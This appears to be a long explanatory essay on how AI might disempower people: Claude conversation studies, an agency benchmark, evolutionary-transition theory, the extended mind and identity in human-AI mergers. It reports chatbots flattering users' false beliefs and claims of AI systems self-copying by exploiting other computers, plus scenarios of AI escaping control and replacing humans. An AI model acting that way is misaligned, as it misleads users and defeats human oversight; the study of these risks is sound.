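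### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, addresses the lack of data on real conversations by examining 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Under its definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

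A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. Asking what to do about a minor decision would count as mild potential for distorted action, and regularly delegating significant decisions would count as moderate. The nurse's single request falls near the line between mild and moderate.

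Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. These cases usually arose when the chatbot agreed too eagerly with a user's existing belief, for example that relatives or the government were persecuting them. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

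The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Over 50 or 100 exchanges, some users asked the chatbot to write their romantic messages word for word and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for ordinary decisions, which looks like subordination, though some of it was role play.

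The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who had sent messages the chatbot had drafted came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the chatbot.

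In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, mostly from 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or values, which often included regret. Many of the users who gave a thumbs-up would pass Frankfurt's test of satisfaction, but some would probably fail Christman's if they learned how they had come to their beliefs.

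These ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to favour them, on 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over. When they used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little. So training on such scores might not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

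The study covers only one company's product. It also treats each conversation separately, so it could not track what happened to users after they asked for advice. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the change came from the models, the users, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating. They also concede that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If so, an assistant that refused to decide for its users would be overriding their wishes to protect their autonomy.

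### Testing whether assistants support agency

Researchers can invent such conversations to see how different assistants respond. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models this way in *HumanAgencyBench*. One AI wrote 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and another marked the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
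|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants help to work out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
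| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The nurse's request belongs under "defer important decisions", which means leaving the decision to the user. The simulated users said they would act on the answer and gave reasons, such as stress, for the AI to choose. Models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent in this category, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8.

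Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at leaving people's values alone, with 25.1 per cent against 56.2 for Meta's. In those tests, a user might care more about palindromes than about money, and the assistant lost points for steering her towards the money. A model that pushes back when a user tries to hand over a decision may also push back when she has made an odd one herself, so developers may find it hard to do well in both cases.

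Newer models were not reliably better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. On clarifying questions, the newest models did much better than most of the older ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. They do show that support for users' agency doesn't necessarily improve as models become more capable.

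People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, each person's agreement with the rest averaged 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI marker's agreement with the average human score was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore advise against using the benchmark to rank models or training models to maximize their scores on it.

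The tests also consist of a single message and a single reply, which suits some accounts of autonomy better than others. The nurse had already spent a week trying to decide, and an assistant that told her only she could decide would have left her undecided. On a relational account, it might have supported her autonomy better by asking what she would miss about the ward, giving an honest opinion and then asking what she thought was wrong with it. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomized trials to find out how such behaviours affect people. A trial on job choices would have to last a year or more, and researchers would have to ask participants at the end why they had taken their current jobs.

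## How independent organisms became parts of larger ones, and whether humans could

Mitochondria, the small structures that release energy inside human cells, descend from bacteria that lived on their own, but they can't leave the cell. They are good evidence that an independent organism can become a component of something else and stay one. By contrast, a nurse who regrets taking an AI's career advice can stop asking for it.

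*Scaffolding individuality* (Griesemer and Shavit, 2023) defines an evolutionary transition in individuality as becoming part of a new reproducing collective while losing the capacity to reproduce independently. This has happened several times. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes, which a cell copies together. Two microbes combined to form the kind of cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Later, some cells stayed together after dividing, and their descendants became bodies, in which most cells work and die while only eggs and sperm give rise to offspring. Whole animals have also formed such collectives, as in a honeybee colony, where the queen does nearly all the reproducing.

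The cells in a body are close relatives, so a skin cell that leaves no offspring still helps copies of its own genes to survive. The microbes that formed the complex cell were unrelated and had no such common interest. People and AI would also be unrelated, so the mitochondrion, which descends from one of those microbes, is a closer precedent than the body.

### From bacterium to mitochondrion

Probably between one and a half and two billion years ago, a bacterium began living in close contact with an archaeon, a different type of microbe. Nobody knows how this started. They may have fed on each other's waste, or one may have attacked the other. The bacterium eventually ended up inside the archaeon, either by being engulfed or by invading. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), treats this as the step that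 decided the fate of both partners. If the host died, the bacteria inside it died too, and when it divided, they passed to its daughter cells.

The bacteria then lost most of their genes. The host now supplied what some genes used to provide, so mutations that destroyed those genes did no harm. Other genes moved to the host. When one of the bacteria broke open, pieces of its DNA sometimes ended up in the host's chromosomes, and once a gene worked there, the remaining bacteria could lose their copies. Genes rarely moved the other way, because a host that broke open died along with everything inside it.

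Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, while most free-living bacteria have thousands. The cell's nucleus holds the genes for more than 1,000 proteins that mitochondria need, including the ones that copy mitochondrial DNA. Mitochondria therefore can't survive outside the cell, and the nucleus largely controls how many the cell makes.

Some conflict remains. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother. Rainey explains that if they came from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the same offspring, and harmful mutations could spread. Cancer is a similar conflict, in which a cell divides without limit at the expense of the body.

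### Why dependence is not enough

Natural selection can act on something as a whole only if things of that kind vary, reproduce and pass on traits that affect how many offspring they leave. Biologists call such a thing an evolutionary individual. A cell with its mitochondria qualifies, because the whole cell divides and its daughters resemble it.

Dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions. Most residents of a large city couldn't live for long without its water pipes and power lines, but the city doesn't produce new cities that inherit its street plan. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, makes this objection to treating human societies as evolutionary individuals. He argues that a society's members may become inseparable without the society becoming able to reproduce. Similarly, an accountant who can't work without a chatbot hasn't become part of a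 new organism, because the two don't reproduce as a unit.

It is hard to see how a whole could begin to reproduce if its parts have only ever reproduced separately. Reproduction is complicated, so natural selection presumably built it, but selection can't act on wholes until they reproduce. Rainey suggests that the surroundings can make wholes reproduce at first, which he calls scaffolding. For example, reeds standing apart in a pond might each support a separate mat of microbes. When one mat dies, cells from another drift over and start a new one on the empty reed, so the mats reproduce although no cell has evolved to make them do so.

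Rainey describes an experiment that imposed this kind of reproduction on bacteria. Two strains differed only in that one glowed red and the other green, and an equal mixture looked yellow. The experimenters put mixtures in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each remaining well to start two new ones, with about 100 cells apiece. Green cells grew faster. When the experimenters chose the surviving wells at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds, but when they kept the yellowest wells, the mixtures survived. Selection on whole wells had overcome the green cells' advantage, although neither strain needed the other.

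Rainey expects further selection to favour cells that keep the mixture balanced by themselves. This happened in computer models, and offspring communities continued to resemble their parents even after the modellers removed the outside rule.

### An AI for every child

Rainey's 2023 proposal replaces the experimenters with a social rule. A law, or a custom enforced through social pressure, might require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy what it has learned onto a new device for each child. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Under such a rule their AIs would too, and selection could act on each person and AI as a pair. If some pairs left more children, both the people and the AIs in them would become more common.

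Rainey thinks this would quickly make people depend on their AIs, which depend on people from the start. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information still on them. People also hand down hammers, which he accepts can affect their owners' chances of survival. But a hammer barely responds to its owner, while an AI can learn from its owner and change what she does next.

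Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing his paper, describes this line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the issue.

Two years later, he and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier proposed a different possibility in the journal PNAS. The opening of their article, quoted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a worldwide AI that advises people, coordinates what they do, and learns from them without reproducing. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) adds that humans might supply reproduction and energy while the AI served as the information centre. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary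 individual?* (2025) summarizes this as humans becoming subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity.

It is hard to see how an AI without offspring could be part of something that reproduces. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing three routes. "Autogenic" means the new part comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from humans, rather than joining from outside.

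| Route | What would happen | Does the pair reproduce as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Companies keep retraining a system that has no offspring, and it changes which people thrive | No |
| Reproducing AI | AIs copy themselves and evolve, and people form lasting partnerships with them | Yes, if the partnerships are reliable |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass their AI on to their children | Yes |

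Rainey places today's chatbots on the first route, which doesn't meet the conditions. A persistent AI could still act as a scaffold, and he considers it a borderline case if people could have children only in conjunction with a particular system. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a transition. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the new paper doesn't predict a transition, a more cautious position than he took in 2023.

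AI would have to pass from parent to child more strictly than culture usually does. Nejad Kourki cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that people learn from so many others that a cultural trait usually has no clear parent. The same is true of an AI assistant. Two children who use the same company's model have almost the same AI, whatever their parents used, and the next update changes both. A parent can pass on mainly stored memories and settings, and that inheritance ends if a teenager resets her assistant.

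### Will AI evolve by itself?

The route through reproducing AI has led to a dispute in PNAS. In the article that began it, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios (abstract in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). In breeder scenarios, people decide which AIs to copy, as farmers choose which cattle to breed, while in ecosystem scenarios AIs spread and compete in an open environment.

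The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that evolved creatures have interests of their own because their genes' future depends on what they do, while a chatbot faces no comparable consequences whether or not it deceives its user. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry accepts that this is somewhat risky but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics.

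Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. For that, copies would have to differ in ways that affected how well they spread, over many rounds of copying outside human control. Even then, the AIs might not become partners to humans. Rainey describes a cancer in dogs that began as one animal's own cells and now spreads from dog to dog as a separate lineage. An AI that escaped and evolved might be more like that tumour than a mitochondrion, and people would then have to worry about being harmed by it rather than absorbed.

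Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that current trends in AI aren't yet evidence of a major transition, though a human-machine symbiosis would be one if it created a new kind of individual.

### Businesses that copy themselves

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* also gives an example that doesn't involve parents and children. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey thinks that could change if an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, because someone could then copy the system into a new setting and recruit new people to work with it.

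Suppose an insurer has an AI that assesses claims, trains clerks and recommends whom to promote. An investor buys a copy, installs it in another city and hires 40 people. The new firm handles claims much as the insurer does, and if it does well, other investors buy copies of its AI. A clerk who often overrules the AI makes her firm less like the original insurer and probably slower. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines and decisions.

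Fast-food franchises have long used printed manuals to copy their methods from one restaurant to another. An AI could also copy much of the judgement that a manual leaves to the manager. Rainey's example therefore seems more plausible than compulsory family AIs, and it is a biological version of the competition that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

But many businesses would grow rather than reproduce. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares growth to an aspen spreading over a hillside. An organism can outcompete its neighbours this way, but he thinks only reproduction produces the complex adaptations of a highly integrated individual. An insurer that opens 40 branches and updates them all from head office has only grown, and Sterelny remarks that a large tree isn't fitter just for having more cells. A firm with a valuable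 AI has good reason to keep control of every copy, so independent offspring might be rare. This would slow the evolution Rainey describes, but it would do little to protect the clerk, because a single growing insurer can also dismiss people who overrule its AI.

The clerk would still be much freer than a mitochondrion. McShea points out that people belong to many overlapping groups and can usually change roles, while the cells in a body specialize irreversibly. The clerk has a family, perhaps a tennis club, and might find another job. Being able to change jobs would protect her less if every insurer had bought the same AI.

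### Natural selection is slow, and design is fast

Suppose one type of human-AI pair starts as 1 per cent of the population and leaves 5 per cent more children than the others, which would be a large advantage. It would take about 94 generations, or some 2,350 years at 25 years each, to make up half the population, and no AI product is likely to last that long.

Changes to the human brain could take even longer. *Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, suggests that selection might remove brain functions that AI makes unnecessary, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and a large head makes birth riskier. But the relevant gene variants are usually rare and recessive, so this could take thousands of generations.

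Cultural selection could act much sooner. If a type of business had the same 5 per cent advantage and copied itself every three months, it would go from 1 per cent to half of the market in about 24 years. Habits and ideas can spread faster than businesses. *Cognition spaces* (2026) notes that for most of history ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions, which limited them to what people could handle and cared about. It suggests that AI loosens this limit, and that human-AI pairs might eventually become a new unit of selection, under pressures that people find increasingly hard to understand.

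A company that wants its users to be more dependent can change the assistant for all of them in one update, while natural selection would require dependent users to have more children. Over the next few decades, managers and software developers are therefore far more likely than natural selection to turn people into components of a larger system, as Marx would have expected.

### Who ends up in command

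Rainey writes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control. Selection would act on the combined entity regardless of where its parts came from, so humans could end up like mitochondria even though they made the AI.

He is right that the partner that starts a merger is not guaranteed to end up in control, but the complex cell is an awkward example. The nucleus descends from the archaeon, so the partner that started the merger ended up in control if the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, but not if the bacterium invaded. The example does show that partners can end up with very unequal roles, whichever of them started the merger.

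Information can accumulate on one side of a human-AI partnership too. When a clerk corrects an AI's assessment, the firm can store the correction and copy it to every office, but what she learns from the AI leaves with her when she retires. In this comparison, the AI would be the nucleus. But the nucleus controls mitochondria because it holds genes they need to reproduce. To gain similar power over humans, an AI would have to control something that people need in order to have and raise children and can no longer provide themselves. According to the Max Planck Institute, AI already influences people's choice of partner and their access to education, but that is still far from making it impossible to have a family without AI.

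At present AI is the dependent partner, since people build its chips and run its power stations. Robots might one day take over that work. An AI that no longer needed people would have little reason to stay in the partnership, and the danger would then be that it replaced them.

### Reproduction and agency

When biologists say that cells lost autonomy as they became parts of bodies, they mostly mean that the cells lost control over their own reproduction, which is different from losing agency in the ordinary sense. A couple who can conceive only with the help of a fertility clinic have lost some reproductive independence but still make their own decisions about the rest of their lives, while a clerk with six children may have no say in her work. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion presumably never had agency in the ordinary sense, so its history can't show how a creature loses it.

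Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a published response to Rainey and Hochberg, that a group can be an evolutionary individual without thinking as one, and that people and AI can think together more closely without becoming a new unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration, from ordinary tool use to a joint system that maintains and revises its own picture of events. Nobody has established that any human-AI pair has reached the fifth level. Shi also argues that dependence alone doesn't determine who is in control.

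Reproduction and agency might be connected over a very long time. McShea argues that selection on a larger whole tends to remove parts from its members. He cites the mitochondrion's lost genes and the cells of highly integrated bodies, which have fewer internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms. If selection acted on human-AI pairs for long enough, it might remove abilities that people need to make their own decisions. McShea finds little evidence that living in societies has done this to humans so far.

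Societies may not need more control over their members as they become more complex. In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) treats human society as a possible transition in progress. According to Nejad Kourki, Carmel predicts that society's control over individuals will increase. Nejad Kourki responds by citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities developed sophisticated social systems without that much control from above.

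Hochberg doesn't think a transition would necessarily be threatening. He says many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". This is true of the complex cell, and the bacterium's descendants now live in almost every animal and plant. But it is the larger system that becomes more stable, and someone who values making her own decisions has no reason to give that up just because the system would last longer.

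### What institutions could do

Unlike bacteria, people can foresee a transition like this, discuss it and pass laws about it. Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how governments and other institutions shape people's relationship with AI.

Rainey thinks a transition through inherited AI could begin unintentionally, since a custom could start it as well as a law. A legislature could refuse to make parents hand down their AIs, or could give every child the right to start with an empty device, but it would struggle to stop parents from handing them down by choice. Rainey also worries that a state or a religious group might interfere with what parents pass on and use the inherited algorithms to steer people's behaviour towards its own goals. If the computer models of bacteria are a good guide, ending the practice after many generations might not undo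 its effects.

Müller and colleagues want people to keep central control over all copying of AI that can reproduce. This control must be "absolute and complete", according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry is wary of precautionary rules because they can deprive people of a technology's benefits, but he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

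Businesses may be even harder to influence, because market competition would reward firms whose staff comply with the AI. A government could protect employees who overrule an AI in good faith, though some of them would be wrong and their mistakes would harm customers. It could also require large firms to report how often staff overrule their AI systems, and how many of the staff who did so still work there a year later.

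## Whether the person survives a merger

The argument against merging assumes that a person and her AI are separate, and that one ends up directing the other. Some philosophers reply that an aid becomes part of a person's mind if she relies on it closely enough. On this view, a merger would expand the person's mind to include the AI, and saying that the AI controls her would be as odd as saying that her memory does.

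### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares two museum visitors. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

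"The Extended Mind" considers several differences between Otto and Inga and finds them shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memory by drinking too much. Otto has to read the address while Inga just recalls it, but the Terminator's memories are still his own even though he sees them on a display.

Not every aid qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case: he nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, he automatically believes what he reads there, and he wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it. They think the first three are crucial and are unsure about the fourth. They conclude that Otto himself is a combination of a body and a notebook, so tampering with the notebook might be as serious as tampering with him.

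Critics of the idea that tools can extend the mind object that a notebook works through the senses and never mixes with the brain's processing. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, leaves that dispute open, but she doubts that using a laptop extends the mind and thinks an implant could. She takes up Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it with a chip. It would be strange to say that someone else is doing Diva's division, and a chip in her pocket with an equally good wireless link would do the same job.

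Clark applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears of AI replacing human thought overlook this. He cited Go, where human players made better and more original moves after programs overtook them. In an interview excerpted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, Clark expected people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I."

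### Does an AI assistant qualify?

Someone who uses a chatbot all day can easily meet the first two conditions, but the third, automatic endorsement, is harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto trusts his notebook without verifying it, whereas people should not automatically endorse what a language model tells them. It concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended".

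The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who followed a chatbot's wrong answers about four times in five came much closer to Otto's unquestioning trust than a careful user does. If automatic endorsement makes an aid part of the mind, people extend their minds most fully when they check least, and automation complacency is, awkwardly, almost a requirement for merging. Clark and Chalmers could relax the condition, since people sometimes doubt their own memories too, as when they go back to check that they locked the door. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* favors the looser idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic endorsement but carries risks of fading ability, dependency and manipulation through the extender.

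If a nurse tells an assistant that she has a bad back and it stores the fact, the entry is much like one in Otto's notebook. If the assistant then recommends a job with an insurer, the recommendation doesn't meet the fourth condition, because she has never accepted it before. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses "midtended" for cases in which AI intervenes while a person is still forming an intention. Someone who begins a sentence and accepts the software's ending may have had no particular ending in mind. The paper discusses the risks of lost authenticity, unequal generative power, creative atrophy and alienation.

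An assistant's provider can also change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers asked, but didn't answer, whether Otto would believe something added to his notebook by tampering. They also imagined a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there. They used the twin to show that beliefs can lie outside the head. The example also shows that anyone who can write in the notebook can send Otto to the wrong street. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* notes that technology companies keep much control over the devices that people use as Otto uses his notebook.

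The AI's separate origin doesn't by itself rule it out as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner's mind can hold some of the other's beliefs, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife, Nell, remembered people's names for him at tournaments. But a company can update an AI overnight for millions of users at once, which nobody could do with a spouse. Noller (2025) proposes governing language models as elements of extended human agency, not as moral subjects in their own right. That keeps responsibility with people but doesn't settle how to divide it between the user and the company.

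### A part that directs the rest

Even if the assistant counts as part of its user's mind, it could still direct the rest of her. A phobia, for example, is part of a man's mind, but it may keep him from ever flying, against his better judgement.

Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* describes experiments on patients who have had the connection between the two halves of the brain cut. Researchers show a word only to the right half. The left half usually controls speech, so the patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand picks out the object the word names. If someone asks him why he chose it, he may make up a reason without realizing it.

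The idea that a device can become part of a person's mind is a weaker reply to worries about dependence than it first appears. It may show that nothing outside the person directs her, but it doesn't show that the parts of her that used to form aims and weigh reasons still do so. If a nurse and her AI assistant together make up one enlarged person, and the assistant forms all the aims, that enlarged person has agency, but the nurse's own judgement is only one part of it and sets none of the aims. Calling the device part of her also doesn't make her less vulnerable to losing it. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) suggests that a patient whose memory aid is part of her own cognition doesn't depend on an external device at all. That description may be right, but the patient would still be unable to cope if the aid's battery died.

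### Egan's jewel

Susan Schneider fears that a person who merges with AI might not survive the process. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she imagined someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, adds another years later to connect herself to the internet, and keeps adding more. At what point would she stop being herself? Futurism's *Scientist: Merging Your Brain With AI Would Basically Be Suicide* quotes Schneider's warning that "there will be a point at which you end your life".

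She illustrated the danger with Greg Egan's story *Learning to Be Me* (1995). Nearly everyone in it has a small computer, the jewel, in their head from birth, and only obscure religious sects refuse it. The jewel receives the same signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher corrects it whenever its responses differ from the brain's. By adulthood, the responses match. Surgeons then remove the brain, which would have decayed with age, and the jewel runs the body.

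Schneider argued that the jewel can't be you before the operation, because your brain is still there having thoughts of its own. The operation only gives the jewel a body to control. That seems unlikely to turn the jewel into you, so the operation probably kills you and leaves behind something with your memories.

In Egan's story, the narrator finds one day that his body no longer obeys him. He works out that the teacher has broken down and that he is the jewel. His decisions had always matched his body's movements, so he believed he was choosing what to do, but the brain had been in control all along. In a merger, the person could end up in the jewel's position. If an AI predicted her choices well enough to act on them first, she might feel that every action was hers even though she had no influence.

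### What would have to survive

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells an enhancement called Merge. Over five years, Merge gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is.

| Theory | What a person is | Does she survive Merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Body | The material of her brain and body | No, once it has replaced enough of her brain |
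| Psychological continuity | Her memories, beliefs and character, as they carry on over time | Perhaps, if Merge preserves them |
| Soul | An immaterial mind | Only if the soul stays with her |
| No self | Nothing that lasts, since "I" is a grammatical fiction | There was nobody to survive |

The body theory has trouble explaining how a person survives the ordinary replacement of the body's matter. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* in Nautilus, Schneider quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who points out that even long-lived neurons replace all their molecules within a month. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. A defender of the body theory could reply that a brain is still a living brain after it renews itself, but not after surgeons rebuild it in silicon.

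Copies are a problem for Kurzweil's view. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his brain into an android. He expects to wake up healthy, but he gets out of the scanner with the same tumour while the android begins its life. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person. She considers adding that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time, which would make the man with the tumour Jake and the android an impostor.

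That addition rules out survival by scanning, but not by gradual replacement. A woman who replaces her neurons with chips a few at a time leaves no duplicate and follows a single unbroken path, so on the amended theory she could survive if each change preserved enough of her pattern. Schneider's case is therefore much stronger against scanning than against gradual replacement, where she relies mainly on uncertainty about which theory is true and whether chips can be conscious.

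She thinks doctors might settle the second question. If a chip replaced brain tissue that gives rise to part of conscious experience, and the chip's material couldn't support consciousness, the patient should notice and report a loss. But a chip that sent exactly the right signals to the rest of the brain would presumably produce normal reports even if the experience were gone, so the test can catch a malfunctioning chip but would probably miss this kind of loss.

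Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to require companies to tell customers about the dispute over identity, and suggest something like the counselling people receive before a genetic test. This seems sensible for a single large operation. It is harder to apply to someone who adds a small improvement every other year, because she never has an obvious moment to ask whether she should stop.

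A person's identity can also be at risk without surgery. Some philosophers, including Marya Schechtman, hold that a person needs to construct her own story connecting the events of her life. Turner and Schneider discuss wearable cameras that take pictures throughout the day, which software can edit into a narrative. This might help someone who is losing her memory, but the software might also construct a story that she would otherwise have constructed herself.

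### Survival by degrees

Schneider looks for the point at which a person ends, but Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that there may be no such point. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells until they had made someone exactly like Greta Garbo. He would survive the loss of a few cells and would not survive as Garbo, but no single cell could make the difference between surviving and not surviving. In cases between these extremes, a person could know everything that had happened and have nothing left to discover about whether he was still there.

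Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and a person can have more or fewer of them. Continuity is a chain in which each stage is strongly connected to the next, which for Parfit meant having at least half as many connections as hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. Suppose that Merge replaced 5 per cent of a customer's original memories, intentions and traits in the first year, and 5 per cent of what remained in each later year. The chain would never break, but less than half of the original connections would remain after 14 years, and only about a tenth after 45 years.

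Zohny and Savulescu use the same distinction when they suggest that a sudden merger could amount to the death of a psychological identity while a slow one might preserve it. By those numbers, merging slowly helps only if the process eventually stops or is no faster than the changes people undergo anyway. A woman of seventy doesn't have many direct links with herself at ten, and few people would call that a death.

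Parfit also thought that identity matters less than people suppose. If surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and both people woke up with his memories and character, he couldn't be both of them, but he denied that this would be as bad as dying. He cared about whether the psychological connections continued. On this view, even if Schneider is right that the jewel isn't you, it wouldn't matter much. Many people can't accept this, and someone about to have the operation will probably want to know whether she herself will wake up.

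His view also suggests that it is better to ask how much of a person carries on after a merger than whether she survives it. A merger that kept all her memories but replaced her aims would lose connections that matter, and a chatbot could cause some of the same loss without surgery. Marriage and religious conversion also replace people's aims, but they are not usually losses of agency, provided the person guides the change by her own reasons.

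### When two minds become one

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, leads to a much more definite answer than Parfit's. It identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how much of this interaction is lost if the system is treated as separate parts. Two unconnected computers have a joint Φ of zero.

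Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when several overlapping systems have some Φ, only the one with the most is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna's and Ben's brains each have a Φ of 100. When they talk, the link between them is weak and the pair has a Φ of perhaps 1, so there are two minds. Engineers then join their brains with more and more artificial fibres. As long as the pair's Φ stays below that of each brain, Anna and Ben both still exist. If it rises to 101 while theirs stays at 100, a single mind replaces the two, and neither Anna nor Ben experiences anything any more. Christof Koch, a leading supporter of the theory, has described a merger of this kind.

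If this is right, people who joined their brains could cross this threshold without warning. Supporters of the theory hold that ordinary computers, by contrast, have very little Φ because of how their circuits affect each other, whatever software they run. A person linked to a data centre would therefore probably remain the only conscious party. But if ordinary chips replaced her brain, her consciousness would fade or vanish, even if her behaviour stayed the same.

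The theory is heavily contested. In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, a label other scientists thought unfair. A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested it against a rival theory, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a big enough grid of simple logic gates would have more Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so nobody could tell Anna and Ben where the line was. The exclusion postulate is a reason to be careful about joining brains, but it hasn't been shown to be true.

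Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, are the closest real case to a merger. Each can report what the other's eyes see, and Krista reacts to foods she dislikes when Tatiana eats them. Zohny and Savulescu compare them to a couple who share thoughts and feelings through an interface but remain two people.

### Sharing a mind

Zohny and Savulescu think that mergers between people will come in degrees. At one end are ordinary couples who text each other all day, and at the other is a "singular duo" who think and speak as one. They list eight factors that help to place a couple on this range:

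- how far each can use the other's thoughts and memories
- how far they share the felt quality of experience
- how much information passes between them, and how fast
- how long and how steadily they stay connected
- how much control each keeps over what to share
- how much each relies on the shared content to function
- whether they think of themselves as one
- how quickly the merger happens

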